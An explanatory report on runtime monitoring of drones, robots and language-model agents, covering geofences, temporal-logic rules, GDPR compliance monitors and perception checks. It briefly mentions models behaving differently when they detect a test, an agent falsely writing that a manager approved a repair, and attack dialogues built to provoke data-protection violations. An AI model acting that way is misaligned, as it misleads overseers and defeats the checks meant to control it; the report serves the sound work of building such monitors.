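# Runtime monitoring as a way to keep AI systems within set limits: formal rules, automatic responses and reaction time

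## What a runtime monitor does and why AI systems need one

A runtime monitor is a program that observes another system while it runs and reports whether its behaviour so far satisfies a specification. A specification is a rule about behaviour precise enough for a program to check, such as "stay below 400 feet" or "never ship an order before the payment arrives". Engineers attach monitors to aircraft, cars, medical devices and trading systems, and more recently to software agents built on large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. In most of these settings, a correct report is not enough, because the system must also react in time to prevent harm. A drone heading for a runway, for example, has to stop or turn before it gets there, so the monitor's builders must know which reaction will prevent the harm and how much time there is for it.

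Software engineers developed runtime monitoring under the name "runtime verification". *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider et al., 2018) defines this as the analysis of a program's execution traces against formal specifications. The idea also comes from the interlock, a device long used in industry to block a dangerous action while some condition holds, such as the switch that stops a microwave oven when its door opens.

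### The monitoring loop

A small drone might be permitted to fly over one stretch of road and nowhere else. The virtual fence that confines it to that area is called a geofence. Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues' *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS* (unmanned aircraft systems) divides a geofence's work into four steps: load the limits, navigate within them, identify impending violations, and act to avoid them. Once the limits are loaded, the system observes, checks, decides and acts, repeating this loop with every new position reading.

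NASA has built such a system. In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues describe a unit that is carried on the drone but works independently of its autopilot. Before the flight, the operator loads the corner points of the permitted and forbidden regions and some figures on how the vehicle moves. In the air, the unit takes position readings from satellite navigation and from a second source, which in the tests was a network of small radio transmitters on the ground. A trace is the time-ordered record of what a monitor observes, in this case a series of positions.

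With each update, the software uses two separate methods to work out whether the drone is inside or outside each region. One draws a line outward from the drone and counts how often it crosses the region's edge (an odd number means inside), and the other counts how many times the edge winds around the drone. In the general theory, each check returns a verdict of violated, satisfied, or not yet decided. For the rule "stay inside", the verdict remains undecided while the drone obeys, since it could still leave later, and becomes "violated" if it does. The rule "Do not take off until the position signal is good" can be satisfied for the rest of the flight, once a good signal arrives. Safeguard's own outputs are simpler, with each of its two signal lines reading either "compliant" or "violation".

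A moving drone cannot stop on the spot, so Young and colleagues gave every region three boundaries. The hard boundary is the limit the drone must never cross. The terminate boundary lies a distance ε before it, where ε is the farthest the drone could still travel after its flight is terminated. The warning boundary is farther still from the hard boundary, at a distance that depends on ε multiplied by ρ, a factor greater than one that the operator can tune. Because ε depends on the state of the vehicle, both distances change during the flight, and a fast drone gets its warning earlier than a slow one.

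The warning line usually runs to the autopilot, which can then turn the drone away. The terminate line runs to a separate mechanism that opens a parachute or cuts power to the motors. Either action is a fallback, a simple, trusted behaviour that takes over when a monitor intervenes. The mechanism is kept separate from the autopilot because the autopilot may be what has failed.

Young and colleagues tested both responses over a street at NASA's Langley Research Center, using an eight-rotor drone whose flight plan took it towards a forbidden intersection at 8 metres per second. When everything worked, the drone received the warning, backed away and tried again, three times in all. The first warning came farthest from the intersection because the drone was flying fastest then. In another flight, they simulated an autopilot that did not respond to any commands. The drone flew straight through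 the warning boundary, and Safeguard forced it to land short of the intersection when it reached the terminate boundary. In a further series of flights, Safeguard had no control over the drone and only recorded its decisions as the drone repeatedly crossed a fence. It produced no false alarms and no misses. The developers ran all these trials themselves, on one campus, and Young and colleagues add that the estimate of ε still needs work, especially for wind and other types of aircraft.

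### Testing, proof and audit

Testing before release runs the system on cases that testers choose, in a place where a failure does little damage. A hundred approaches to the fence in calm air would be good evidence of how the drone approaches it in calm air, but weaker evidence of how it would do so in gusty wind with a damaged antenna.

Mathematical proof in advance covers far more behaviours than runtime monitoring does. In model checking, as *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) explains, an algorithm checks every behaviour that a formal model of the system allows. Either all of them satisfy the required property or the algorithm returns a counterexample, a possible run that breaks it. A monitor checks only the run that actually happens, so its guarantees are weaker, but it checks the real system rather than a model. *Monitoring, Checking, and Steering of Real-Time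 Systems* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2002) places monitoring in the gap between formal verification, which examines all executions of a design that may differ from the program engineers eventually build, and testing, which examines the program itself but only some of its executions.

The methods also work together. Young and colleagues used a theorem prover on Safeguard's boundary-detection algorithms, which are small, and found awkward region shapes that needed special handling. They did not try to prove anything about the drone's autopilot, which is large and often comes from a third party. This approach recurs throughout the field. Engineers may be able to prove something about a simple monitor even when the component it watches is too complex for proof.

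Sources disagree about how much a simple monitor reduces the need to check the complex component it watches. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of NASA recommendations for civil aviation, Brat and Pai (2023) compare their position with that of an industry standard, ASTM F3269-21. The standard supports using monitors around functions that have not gone through the traditional development checks, although it warns designers against using a monitor to make up for poor design. Brat and Pai do not relax those checks for monitored functions. They reason that safety is a property of the whole assembled system, and that a well-tested component protects against hazardous interactions that the monitor's designers did not foresee. Their position looks safer, since a system whose monitor constantly has to intervene depends on its fallback each time.

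An auditor reads stored logs after the fact to establish what the system did and whether it broke a rule. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a short construction to show that auditing differs from monitoring mostly in timing. If a monitor receives the first entry of a log, then the first two, and so on to the end, the resulting list of verdicts is an audit. Any monitor can therefore serve as an auditor, but an auditor can't always serve as a monitor, because it may rely on later entries to interpret earlier ones and may take a week to finish.

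An audit can support a penalty, and the prospect of a penalty may deter violations. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for violations in 18 drone operations between 2023 and 2025. One fine was for flying near emergency aircraft at a wildfire, and it came too late to protect those aircraft.

### Checking, steering and acting in time

The field uses its terms loosely. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report from a European research network, lists runtime monitoring, trace analysis, passive testing and runtime enforcement among the names in use for runtime verification. Brat and Pai note that authors often treat "monitoring", "verification" and "assurance" as synonyms. This matters to anyone who buys or assesses such a system, because any of these three words can be used for all three jobs, and a product may do one of them well and the others not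 at all.

Active checking means producing a verdict while the system runs. A verification monitor, as *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) defines it, only checks and does not influence or change the program's execution.

*Steering of Real-Time Systems Based on Monitoring and Checking* (Sokolsky, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) defines automated steering as "external alteration of the system's behavior" in response to a deviation from requirements. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with a lift. The checker compares the height at which the cabin has stopped with the height of the floor. If the difference is too large, it raises an alarm, which triggers a software interlock that locks the door before the program can open it. Steering adds a risk that checking alone does not have, because the intervention itself may do harm. For example, an emergency brake that fires on a motorway when nothing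 is ahead can cause a collision.

A company can keep a monitor's check but remove its automatic response. The drone maker DJI introduced a geofence in 2013 to keep its customers from straying into restricted airspace. In January 2025, the former no-fly zones in its American apps became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the pilot sees an alert and remains in control (DJI, 2025). The app still compares the drone's position with a map, but the response now depends on a pilot who may be looking elsewhere.

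Timeliness means completing the reaction before the harm occurs. A system can check and steer correctly and still be late. Kim and colleagues ran into this problem with an inverted pendulum, a pole that stays upright only because a motor keeps moving the cart beneath it. A controller sent the motor a new voltage every 20 milliseconds. The researchers installed a faulty controller that worked for a while and then got stuck on one random value, and the monitor had to switch to a trusted safety controller. It did so in every experiment, but observing, checking and switching took 320 milliseconds on average, so about 16 faulty commands reached the motor first. The pole still stayed up because the pendulum was slow enough to tolerate them. The delay came from a data buffer that held back small messages. In preliminary runs without the buffer, the monitor made the switch within a single 20-millisecond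 cycle.

Kim and colleagues also considered pausing the program until the checker approves each output, to keep any bad value from getting out. This works only where a delay is acceptable. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, point out that a monitor cannot pause the physical environment. They add that much of the traditional work on enforcement changes a system's behaviour only when it is about to break a rule, which may be too late for a self-learning system in the physical world. A drone flying towards the fence at 8 metres per second from one metre away has not yet broken a rule, but it will reach the fence in an eighth of a second. Some of the newer methods, such as shields, therefore look ahead and block any action that leaves no safe way to continue.

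### Why learned systems make monitoring attractive

According to Rueß and Burton's *Safe AI* (2022), engineers have traditionally argued that a machine is safe because a responsible human can take over, the machine behaves deterministically and can therefore be tested, and its operating conditions are well defined. Certification also assumes that the specification is correct and complete before operation begins. Rueß and Burton argue that systems that learn from data undermine all of these assumptions. Their running example is automatic emergency braking, where the car must react faster than any driver could, using a learned model of the road, in surroundings that nobody can list in full.

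Könighofer and colleagues argue that engineers cannot verify a learning system's safety beforehand, even if it happens to be safe, because nobody knows in advance what it will do and its choices are often partly random. Engineers can, however, observe each choice as the system makes it and correct the bad ones.

For language models, there is a gap between test results and behaviour in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, give two reasons for it. Evaluators mostly work in controlled settings that leave out real-world dynamics, and a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can also shift by about 5 to 20 percentage points from one test format to another. According to the *International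 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real deployment, in which case good behaviour in the test is poor evidence of behaviour outside it.

Better tests may narrow the gap. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes replaying realistic use before release to forecast how often a model will misbehave, a forecast developers can later check. This is hardest for models that use tools, because a faithful replay may have to reconstruct files, accounts and other outside conditions that keep changing. These models can also do damage through their actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that autonomous agents leave people less opportunity to step in before a failure causes harm, which is a direct argument for checking actions automatically as they happen.

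Companies also have a commercial reason to use runtime monitors. Most companies that put a language model into a product buy access to it from a developer. They can see the model's inputs and outputs but not its source code or internal parameters, yet they still carry much of the risk. Alamdari and colleagues cite the 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for false statements by its chatbot. They designed their monitors for companies in this position, so the monitors work with only the inputs and outputs.

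### What a monitor cannot do

A monitor checks only what its rule covers. A drone that falls on a pedestrian while inside its fence has still complied with the fence rule. If someone enters one corner of the region incorrectly, the monitor will enforce the wrong fence. Young and colleagues treat the boundary data as the most error-prone of the limits that operators load before flight.

Rueß and Burton maintain that learned systems operate in surroundings too open for anyone to specify correct behaviour in full. If so, whoever writes a monitor's rule faces the same difficulty as the tester, which partly undermines the case for monitoring. A geofence avoids much of this difficulty because it specifies an outcome to prevent, whatever the cause, but a rule such as "Do not give customers misleading advice" doesn't define a violation as clearly.

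A monitor cannot detect violations of some rules, even clear ones. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule that a valid invoice must eventually be paid. However long the invoice goes unpaid, the payment may still come later. Adding a thirty-day deadline makes the rule checkable. Temporal logic, the usual notation for rules about order and time, makes the difference between the two versions explicit.

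A monitor is also limited by the accuracy of the trace it reads. Satellite positions degrade near tall buildings, and Rueß and Burton mention manhole covers that produce false radar echoes. The problem is greater for text, because some component must first decide whether a sentence counts as a confirmed payment or a warm greeting. This component, called a labelling function, turns raw signals or text into the true-or-false facts that a specification refers to. Alamdari and colleagues prove that when their monitor reports a violation, no later behaviour could undo it, but the proof assumes that the labelling function never makes a mistake.

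## Writing the operating limits as formal rules

A drone's manual might contain the sentence "Remain within the approved area and stop promptly when warned." A pilot can follow this instruction, but a program can check it only after someone has decided how to measure the distance to the edge of the area, what speed counts as stopped, and how many seconds "promptly" allows. People writing a specification spend most of their effort on these decisions and write the formula near the end.

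### From a sentence to a checkable rule

Whoever writes a rule first lists the facts it depends on, all of which the monitor must be able to observe. For the drone, these are its position, its speed and whether the warning is on. Each fact then needs a threshold and a unit. In *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schirmer (2025) gives the example of a drone that must take up a position behind a ship before landing on it. Schirmer expresses "behind" as two metres minus the drone's distance from a point 20 metres behind the ship, given the ship's current heading. The drone is in position when the result is zero or more.

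Some rules also set an order or a deadline. *Machine Understandable Policies and GDPR Compliance Checking* (2020) identifies the time phrases in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). For instance, people may withdraw consent "at any time", and a company must tell them so "prior to giving consent". A monitor can check such requirements only if the trace records when each event happened.

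Whoever writes the rules must also write down the exceptions. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file of rules for AI agents that names an owner and gives each exception a justification, an expiry date and the name of whoever approved it.

The rule's owner, the person responsible for the law, manual or contract clause behind it, should give final approval. Whoever writes the formula shows the owner example traces and asks which ones should pass. The most useful examples lie close to the limits, such as a transfer of exactly 10,000 or an approval that arrives a minute after the payment. Language models can draft a formula from an English sentence, but the owner still has to confirm how it treats such cases.

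### Linear temporal logic

Engineers could write every check in ordinary program code instead of a formal specification. Schirmer compares the two for the rule that, within a second of a command to climb, a drone's altitude must rise over three consecutive readings. The specification takes three lines, while the handwritten code takes about forty, including a timer that runs in parallel with the main program. A reader would struggle to work out the rule from the code.

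Linear temporal logic, the most common notation for rules about order, treats a trace as a sequence of steps. At each step, every named fact is either true or false. The logic adds four operators to the familiar "and", "or", "not" and "implies":

- *always p*: p is true now and at every later step.
- *eventually p*: p is true now or at some later step.
- *next p*: p is true at the following step.
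- *p until q*: q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that.

Alamdari and colleagues write "always stop at red lights" as *always (red_light implies stop)*. Rules can also combine operators to set the order of events. Schirmer requires a drone to visit point A, then B, then G by writing *(not at_B until at_A) and (not at_G until at_B) and eventually at_G*.

"Until" is stricter in logic than in English. The rule "Do not ship the product until the customer has paid" seems to translate to *not shipped until paid*, but that formula also requires the payment to happen. If the customer never pays and the company never ships, the company has followed the rule, but the formula is false. Whoever writes the rule has to add *or always not shipped*. Many notations have a separate operator for this, called "weak until".

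### Deadlines, measurements and margins

Linear temporal logic can express the order of events but not the time between them in seconds. Metric temporal logic adds this by attaching a time interval to an operator, so *eventually[0,10 s] landed* means that the aircraft lands within ten seconds. Signal temporal logic also lets rules compare measured quantities with limits, as in *speed ≤ 0.5 m/s*, instead of using facts already given as true or false.

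Because the signals are numbers, a program can also compute how comfortably a trace satisfies a rule. This is the satisfaction margin, which the technical literature calls "robustness". For the rule *altitude ≤ 120 m*, the margin at any moment is 120 minus the altitude. The margin of a longer formula follows from those of its parts:

- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
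- "Always" takes the smallest margin over its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

A trace satisfies the rule if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. A flight that peaks at 117 metres satisfies *always (altitude ≤ 120 m)* with a margin of 3 metres, while one that peaks at 125 metres has a margin of minus 5 metres.

### Two rules translated in full

The first rule is "Stay inside the fence and, on warning, stop within n seconds." Let *d* be the drone's distance in metres from the hard boundary, counted as negative once the drone is outside, and let *v* be its speed over the ground in metres per second. Speed readings rarely settle at exactly zero, so "stopped" becomes *v ≤ 0.5*. The rule is then:

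```
always (d ≥ 0)
and (warning implies eventually[0,n] (v ≤ 0.5))
and always ((not warning and next warning)
            implies next eventually[0,n] (v ≤ 0.5))
```

The last part counts the deadline from the step where the warning comes on. A simpler version, *always (warning implies eventually[0,n] (v ≤ 0.5))*, would set a new deadline at every step while the warning stayed on, so a drone that had stopped and was slowly backing away would have to stop again. The second line covers a warning that is already on at the first reading.

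A drone that reverses direction satisfies this formula because its speed is zero for an instant. If the owner wants the drone to come to rest, the formula should end with *eventually[0,n] always[0,2] (v ≤ 0.5)*, which requires the drone to stay stopped for two seconds.

Suppose a drone produces these readings:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | off | on | on | on | on |
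| *d* (m) | 30 | 22 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| *v* (m/s) | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The fence part has a margin of 12 metres, the smallest distance in the table. If n is 3, the deadline falls at second 4, when the speed is zero, so the stopping part has a margin of 0.5. If n is 2, the lowest speed before the deadline is 2 m/s, and the margin is minus 1.5.

The margin for the whole rule is the smaller of the margins for its two parts. Here one is in metres and the other in metres per second, so engineers have to put them on a common scale before the combined figure means much. The margin also doesn't show how close the drone came to the time limit. With n at 3, the drone stopped at the last permitted moment, but the margin would be the same 0.5 if n were 10. Engineers have to set n based on the drone's stopping distance.

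The second rule is "No transfer above 10,000 without prior human approval", a version of an example that Alamdari and colleagues give for financial software. A first attempt might be *(not large_transfer until approved) or always not large_transfer*. Under this formula, a single approval would permit every later large transfer. The rule has to link each approval to its own transfer, so it needs variables, which first-order temporal logic provides. It also needs an operator for the past, *once p*, which means that p was true at some earlier step.

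```
always, for every transfer x, payee p and amount a:
  (execute(x, p, a) and a > 10,000 euros)
  implies once human_approval(x, p, a)
```

Because the approval names the payee and the amount, approval for 12,000 euros to a landlord does not cover 90,000 euros to someone else. If approvers can revoke an approval, the rule uses *since* instead of *once*. The condition *not revoked(x) since human_approval(x, p, a)* means the approval happened and nobody has revoked it.

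Two transfers of 6,000 euros to the same payee still pass. To catch split payments, the rule must add up the amounts over some period, such as a day. The temporal logics above have no operator for sums, but Schirmer's thesis uses a language called RTLola, which computes running totals and averages from the incoming data.

### Safety rules and liveness rules

Both translations are safety rules, which means any violation shows up in a finite trace and nothing later can undo it. A single reading with the drone outside the fence is a violation, and so is a single large transfer without approval.

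No finite trace can break a liveness rule, because some continuation would always satisfy it. The earlier rule about unpaid invoices, *always (invoice implies eventually paid)*, is a liveness rule. Schirmer points out that a monitor for a rule like "p must keep recurring" may run forever without reaching a verdict.

The thirty-day deadline turns the invoice rule into a safety rule: *always (invoice implies eventually[0,30 days] paid)*. It also makes enforcement possible by setting a latest time to act. Without a deadline, the enforcer could keep putting off the payment by another day and never break the rule. If a bank transfer takes two days, the enforcer must start the payment by day 28, because the payment is already late by the time the monitor can report a violation.

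### Data-protection duties as rules over a trace

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) applies these ideas to the GDPR. Its monitor, C-Trace, sits between a language-model agent and the agent's tools. It records messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasure requests, and labels them with the categories of personal data they carry and the purposes they serve. The main example is a shopping assistant that can look up customers, issue refunds and send marketing emails.

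| Duty | Rule over the trace | Violation by the shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Processing personal data for a purpose requires an earlier consent for that purpose, unless the company relies on a legitimate interest | Sending a marketing email because the customer claims to have consented yesterday |
| Purpose limitation | Every purpose must be on the company's declared list | Exporting an address to an undeclared analytics system |
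| Data minimisation | A tool call may carry only the data categories that its purposes need | Adding a date of birth and government ID to a customer lookup |
| Erasure | After a person's erasure request, no later event may disclose that person's identifier | Reading the customer's details back after the request |

Sánchez and colleagues warned in 2018 that a program cannot check purposes until someone defines "purpose" precisely. Kahani and colleagues define it with a table that assigns each tool a purpose, so that a refund, for example, counts as "support". They let only the application's own opt-in mechanism record consent, so a customer's claim in the chat has no effect.

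The researchers tested the monitor on four agents, for a shop, an airline, a hospital and a bank. All four ran on GPT-4o mini, an older, small model, and the researchers set them up to carry out requests without refusing. Each agent faced 400 dialogues designed to provoke violations. Without a monitor, some groups of attacks succeeded every time. Microsoft's Presidio, a filter that checks individual messages for personal data, let through 98% of the consent attacks on the shop because it does not keep track of whether the customer has consented.

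With perfect labels, C-Trace blocked every violation and raised no false alarms on ordinary requests. This mostly shows that the program implements its rules, because the test for a successful attack checked nearly the same conditions in the same trace. The results with imperfect labels are more informative. When the researchers randomly removed 10% of the data-category labels, up to 12% of violations in a group got through, and when they removed half, up to 60% did. Adding wrong labels at a 10% rate caused false alarms on up to 16% of ordinary dialogues.

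The researchers also gave a language model the text of the GDPR articles and asked it to judge 251 of the violations independently. It agreed with their test in every erasure case but in only 71% of the consent cases, largely because it was unclear when using a support channel for another purpose requires consent. A lawyer has to settle that question before anyone can write the rule.

Two of the rules also cover less than the duties behind them. The consent formula accepts any earlier consent for the purpose, so a customer who consented and then withdrew would still receive the email. The *since* operator would fix this. *Consent verification monitoring* (2022) focuses on this problem and lets whoever writes a rule choose whether granting or revoking consent also applies retroactively. The erasure formula forbids later disclosure but does not check that the company has deleted anything. A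 rule requiring deletion would be another "eventually" rule and would need a deadline.

### Social and ethical norms

Some limits come from ethics or good manners rather than statute. Researchers write them as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, which take a form close to English: "when [event], then [response] within [time limit], unless [exception]".

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, derive such rules for a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. They start from a principle, such as respect for autonomy, and choose something observable to stand for it, here the person's assent. They then link this to a capability of the robot, which in this case is recognising speech. Two of the resulting rules are:

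- When the smoke detector sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

Rules with several exceptions need an agreed order of priority. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) give the example of a firefighting drone in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*. The drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, it must fly home instead. If the temperature exceeds 35 °C, which the researchers take as a sign of fire, the rule prescribes nothing.

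The same English wording has two formal readings, which differ on whether the drone must sound the alarm when the temperature is 40 °C and nobody is near. In De Sanctis and colleagues' code, the temperature exception counts only when a person is also nearby, so the drone must sound the alarm. Under Calinescu and colleagues' definition, any true exception overrides the basic rule, so the drone has no duty to sound it. Showing the owner this example would reveal which meaning they intended.

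### Writing down the operating conditions

A rule that suits a drone over farmland in calm air may be wrong over a town in strong wind. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as place, weather and speed, for which engineers designed a system. They need to write it like any other rule, with named facts, thresholds and units.

For medium-risk drone flights in Europe, operators set out these conditions in a document called a concept of operations and draw the permitted area as polygons in a map file. Schirmer's tool FencyCreator reads that file, adds limits on speed and altitude, and generates the monitor's specification. It also draws safety buffers inside the outer boundary and checks whether the remaining area is still connected. In one example, buffers of 150 and 170 metres left it connected, but buffers of 150 and 250 metres closed a narrow stretch and split the area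 in two, leaving no permitted route to the destination.

A monitor can check only the conditions it can measure. If the document forbids flight in strong wind, the drone needs a wind reading, or a person has to check the forecast before take-off.

### How specifications fail

Some specifications lack a rule or an exception that nobody thought to include. The care robot's second rule lacks an exception for unconscious people, who cannot assent, so it stops the robot from calling for help when help is needed most. Calinescu and colleagues describe a tool that finds such gaps if someone first specifies what must remain possible, in this case calling for help when the person does not respond. The corrected rule forbids the call only when the person is responsive but does not assent. The robot therefore needs a new way to tell whether a person is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and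 checking for an answer.

Vague terms cause a different problem, because whoever writes the rule can always replace them with numbers that look exact. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) consider a robot that must not open the curtains while its user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. They score clothing, with 0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt and 1 for a dress, and count the user as dressed at 0.8. For distress, they combine age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate using fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. The user can at least set the clothing scores, and is the right person to do so. But heart rate is an unreliable sign of distress, since it also rises when someone climbs the stairs. The robot must also either open the curtains or leave them closed, so the calculation still needs a cut-off.

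A threshold that works in one setting can also fail in another. The firefighting drone's 35 °C limit might work in a cool climate, but on a hot afternoon in southern Spain the air alone can exceed it. In Schirmer's simulations of emergency landings, a 400-metre buffer was enough for two fixed-wing aircraft that came down by parachute, but a gyrocopter, which descends slowly on its freely turning rotor, sometimes crossed a 1,200-metre buffer in strong wind. The operator can enlarge the buffer or rule out flying in such winds in the concept of operations.

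Rules that are sensible on their own may conflict. If a person falls and refuses help, and the smoke detector sounds a minute later, one rule requires the care robot to call emergency support by minute three, while another forbids the call before minute four. A tool that compares rules in pairs found this conflict, and Calinescu and colleagues resolve it by shortening the ban to one minute, so that it always ends before the smoke deadline. The shorter ban gives less protection to someone who is conscious and does not want the call, so the decision to change it belongs to the rule's owner rather than the tool. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a similar conflict in patient monitoring. A patient's new consent settings forbid outdoor tracking that is already under way, while another rule requires the tracking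 to continue, and the controller gets stuck.

People reviewing specifications often miss these errors. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether specifications in signal temporal logic would guarantee that a team won a game of capture the flag. Participants chose the correct answer from three options 45% of the time on average. Presenting the formulas as English text or as decision trees made no significant difference. Participants tended to judge specifications valid, so they were usually right about the valid ones but usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they tended to be overconfident.

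This is a good reason to show owners traces as well as formulas. Judging one concrete sequence of events should be easier than imagining every sequence that a formula permits, although Siu and colleagues did not test this. Software can produce traces that make a fault clear to someone who knows no logic. When Calinescu and colleagues checked a faulty design for the care robot, the tool returned a trace in which the robot, which was fetching ingredients when the person fell, called for help only after five minutes.

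The people writing a specification can also state properties it should have and let a program search for a counterexample. Schirmer did this for ten drone specifications whose writers had tested them on flight logs and in simulation and believed them correct. Four contained errors, including a division by zero and wrong default values. One was supposed to warn when fuel fell below 50%, 25% and 10%, but it calculated the fuel used instead of the fuel left, so all three warnings would have come on at take-off and switched off as the tank emptied. The search found this mistake because Schirmer had added a simple requirement that a fuel warning must stay on once it comes on.

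## Checking the rules while the system runs

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) shows how much depends on where engineers attach a monitor. Its example is an incident-response agent that collects diagnostics from a faulty server, saves a checkpoint, repairs the server and sends a report to an outside address. A monitor attached to the agent's tool calls can hold the request to send the report until it reaches a verdict. A monitor that is only notified after each call can check the same rule, but by then the report has already been sent. A monitor that reads only the agent's own text is weaker still, because the agent may write that a manager approved the repair when nobody did.

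Ferrando also gives a test for whether a monitor receives enough information. If two histories produce the same record but the rule requires different verdicts for them, no monitor using that record can get both right. In one experiment, a report on an incident needed prior approval for that incident. Approvals passed through one software channel and reports through another. With events from both channels, sorted by incident, the monitors blocked all six unsafe requests to send a report and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers, an approval for one incident let through a report on another. When the monitor received events only from the reports' channel, it had no record of any approval and blocked both safe reports.

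Filtering can also change what a rule means. Suppose a rule requires an approval within the last six recorded steps before a repair. If an engineer filters out diagnostic events to save computing time, fewer steps separate the approval from the repair, so an approval that was too old can satisfy the rule. Using timestamps instead of step counts avoids this.

### Gaps and errors in the readings

A drone with a top speed of 8 metres per second that reports its position once a second can cover 8 metres between readings. It can cut across the corner of a forbidden area without reporting a position inside it. Engineers can often rule this out with simple geometry. To touch the boundary between two readings, the drone must fly at least its distance from the boundary at the first reading plus its distance at the second. If the two add up to more than 8 metres, it cannot have crossed. Distances of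 5 and 4 metres therefore rule out a crossing, but distances of 3 and 4 metres do not. With ten readings a second, a crossing is possible only when the two distances add up to 0.8 metres or less.

Sensor readings contain errors. According to *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), most tools that monitor streams of sensor data ignore this and may give verdicts that seem more certain than they are. Tools that replace each reading with a range of possible values tend to overestimate the uncertainty. Suppose a drone's altimeter has a fixed but unknown error of up to 2 metres in either direction, and its readings rise from 100 to 105 metres. If the monitor treats the errors in the two readings as unrelated, it calculates that the drone climbed between 1 and 9 metres. The drone actually climbed exactly 5 metres, because the error is the same in both readings and cancels out.

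A monitor can also make the opposite mistake, as *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (2026) shows with a robot's position readings. Suppose the drone must be above 100 metres at one point and below 120 metres at a later one, and the same altimeter reads 99 and then 121. Each reading on its own could be compatible with the rule, the first if the altimeter reads too low and the second if it reads too high. But the altimeter's error is fixed, so the drone must have broken the rule at least once. A monitor that considers each step separately will miss this.

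### Turning images and text into facts

An altitude is already a number, but a labelling function has to extract facts such as "there is a pedestrian ahead" or "the customer has confirmed the payment" from pixels or words. For camera images, this usually takes additional neural networks. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that such networks are often resource-intensive and brittle, and that their outputs may not match the meaning the rule needs. The researchers instead write rules directly about embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents an image. In tests on robots that handle objects, the verdicts agreed closely with the true ones. However, a rule's owner can check a fact called "pedestrian ahead" much more easily than a condition on a list of numbers.

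For text, Alamdari and colleagues use a language model as the labelling function. They give it the agent's latest action and a list of possible facts, sometimes with examples, and ask which facts the action makes true. The labelling function may also need the history, because some facts depend on earlier steps. For instance, whether a package is in the truck depends on every loading and unloading so far.

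### Monitors for neural-network perception

A geofence monitor can compare a position with a map, but during a drive a perception monitor has no true list of the objects on the road to compare with the camera system's results. The system may miss a pedestrian, detect one who isn't there, classify one as a car or get the size wrong, and the monitor has to look for indirect signs of these errors. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) surveys the methods. Some compare the camera system's results with a second sensor or with the laws of physics. Others look for inputs unlike the training data, unusual activity inside the network, or results that change implausibly over time.

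A network's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input resembles its training data. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network assigned a probability of at least 95% to one of the digits for about 4,000 of the pictures.

One remedy is to make the probabilities less extreme. A classifier gives each class a raw score, then converts the scores to probabilities with an exponential formula that exaggerates differences. With three classes, scores of 6, 2 and 1 give the first class 98%, and scores of 12, 2 and 1 give it more than 99.9%, so both results look certain. If the program first divides every score by 3, the probabilities fall to 69% and 94%, and a cut-off of 80% rejects the first result and accepts the second. In the clothing test, dividing by 3 and rejecting anything below 60% removed much of the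 clothing, and the network still handled digits well.

Other monitors check the neurons inside the network. In one method, engineers run all the training data through the network and record which neurons in a chosen layer are on or off for each input. During operation, the monitor gives a warning if the current pattern was never recorded or, when small differences are allowed, if it differs from every recorded pattern by more than a few neurons.

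A second method stores the lowest and highest value each neuron reaches during training and warns when a neuron leaves its range. This can miss unusual combinations of values. For example, if two neurons always rose and fell together in training, an input that makes one high and the other low triggers no warning as long as both values are within their ranges. Engineers can reduce this problem by grouping similar training examples and storing separate ranges for each group. They also try to prove that no values within the ranges can lead the rest of the network to an unsafe output, which is much easier than proving something about every possible image. The monitor then checks at runtime that the values stay within the ranges.

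Consistency checks over time look for errors such as a pedestrian who vanishes between two frames or a car whose label changes to bicycle. PerceMon, a tool that checks such rules written in temporal logic, slows down rapidly as the number of objects in the frame grows. These checks also miss errors that repeat in every frame, such as a pedestrian whom the network never detects. Waiting for several frames leaves less time to react.

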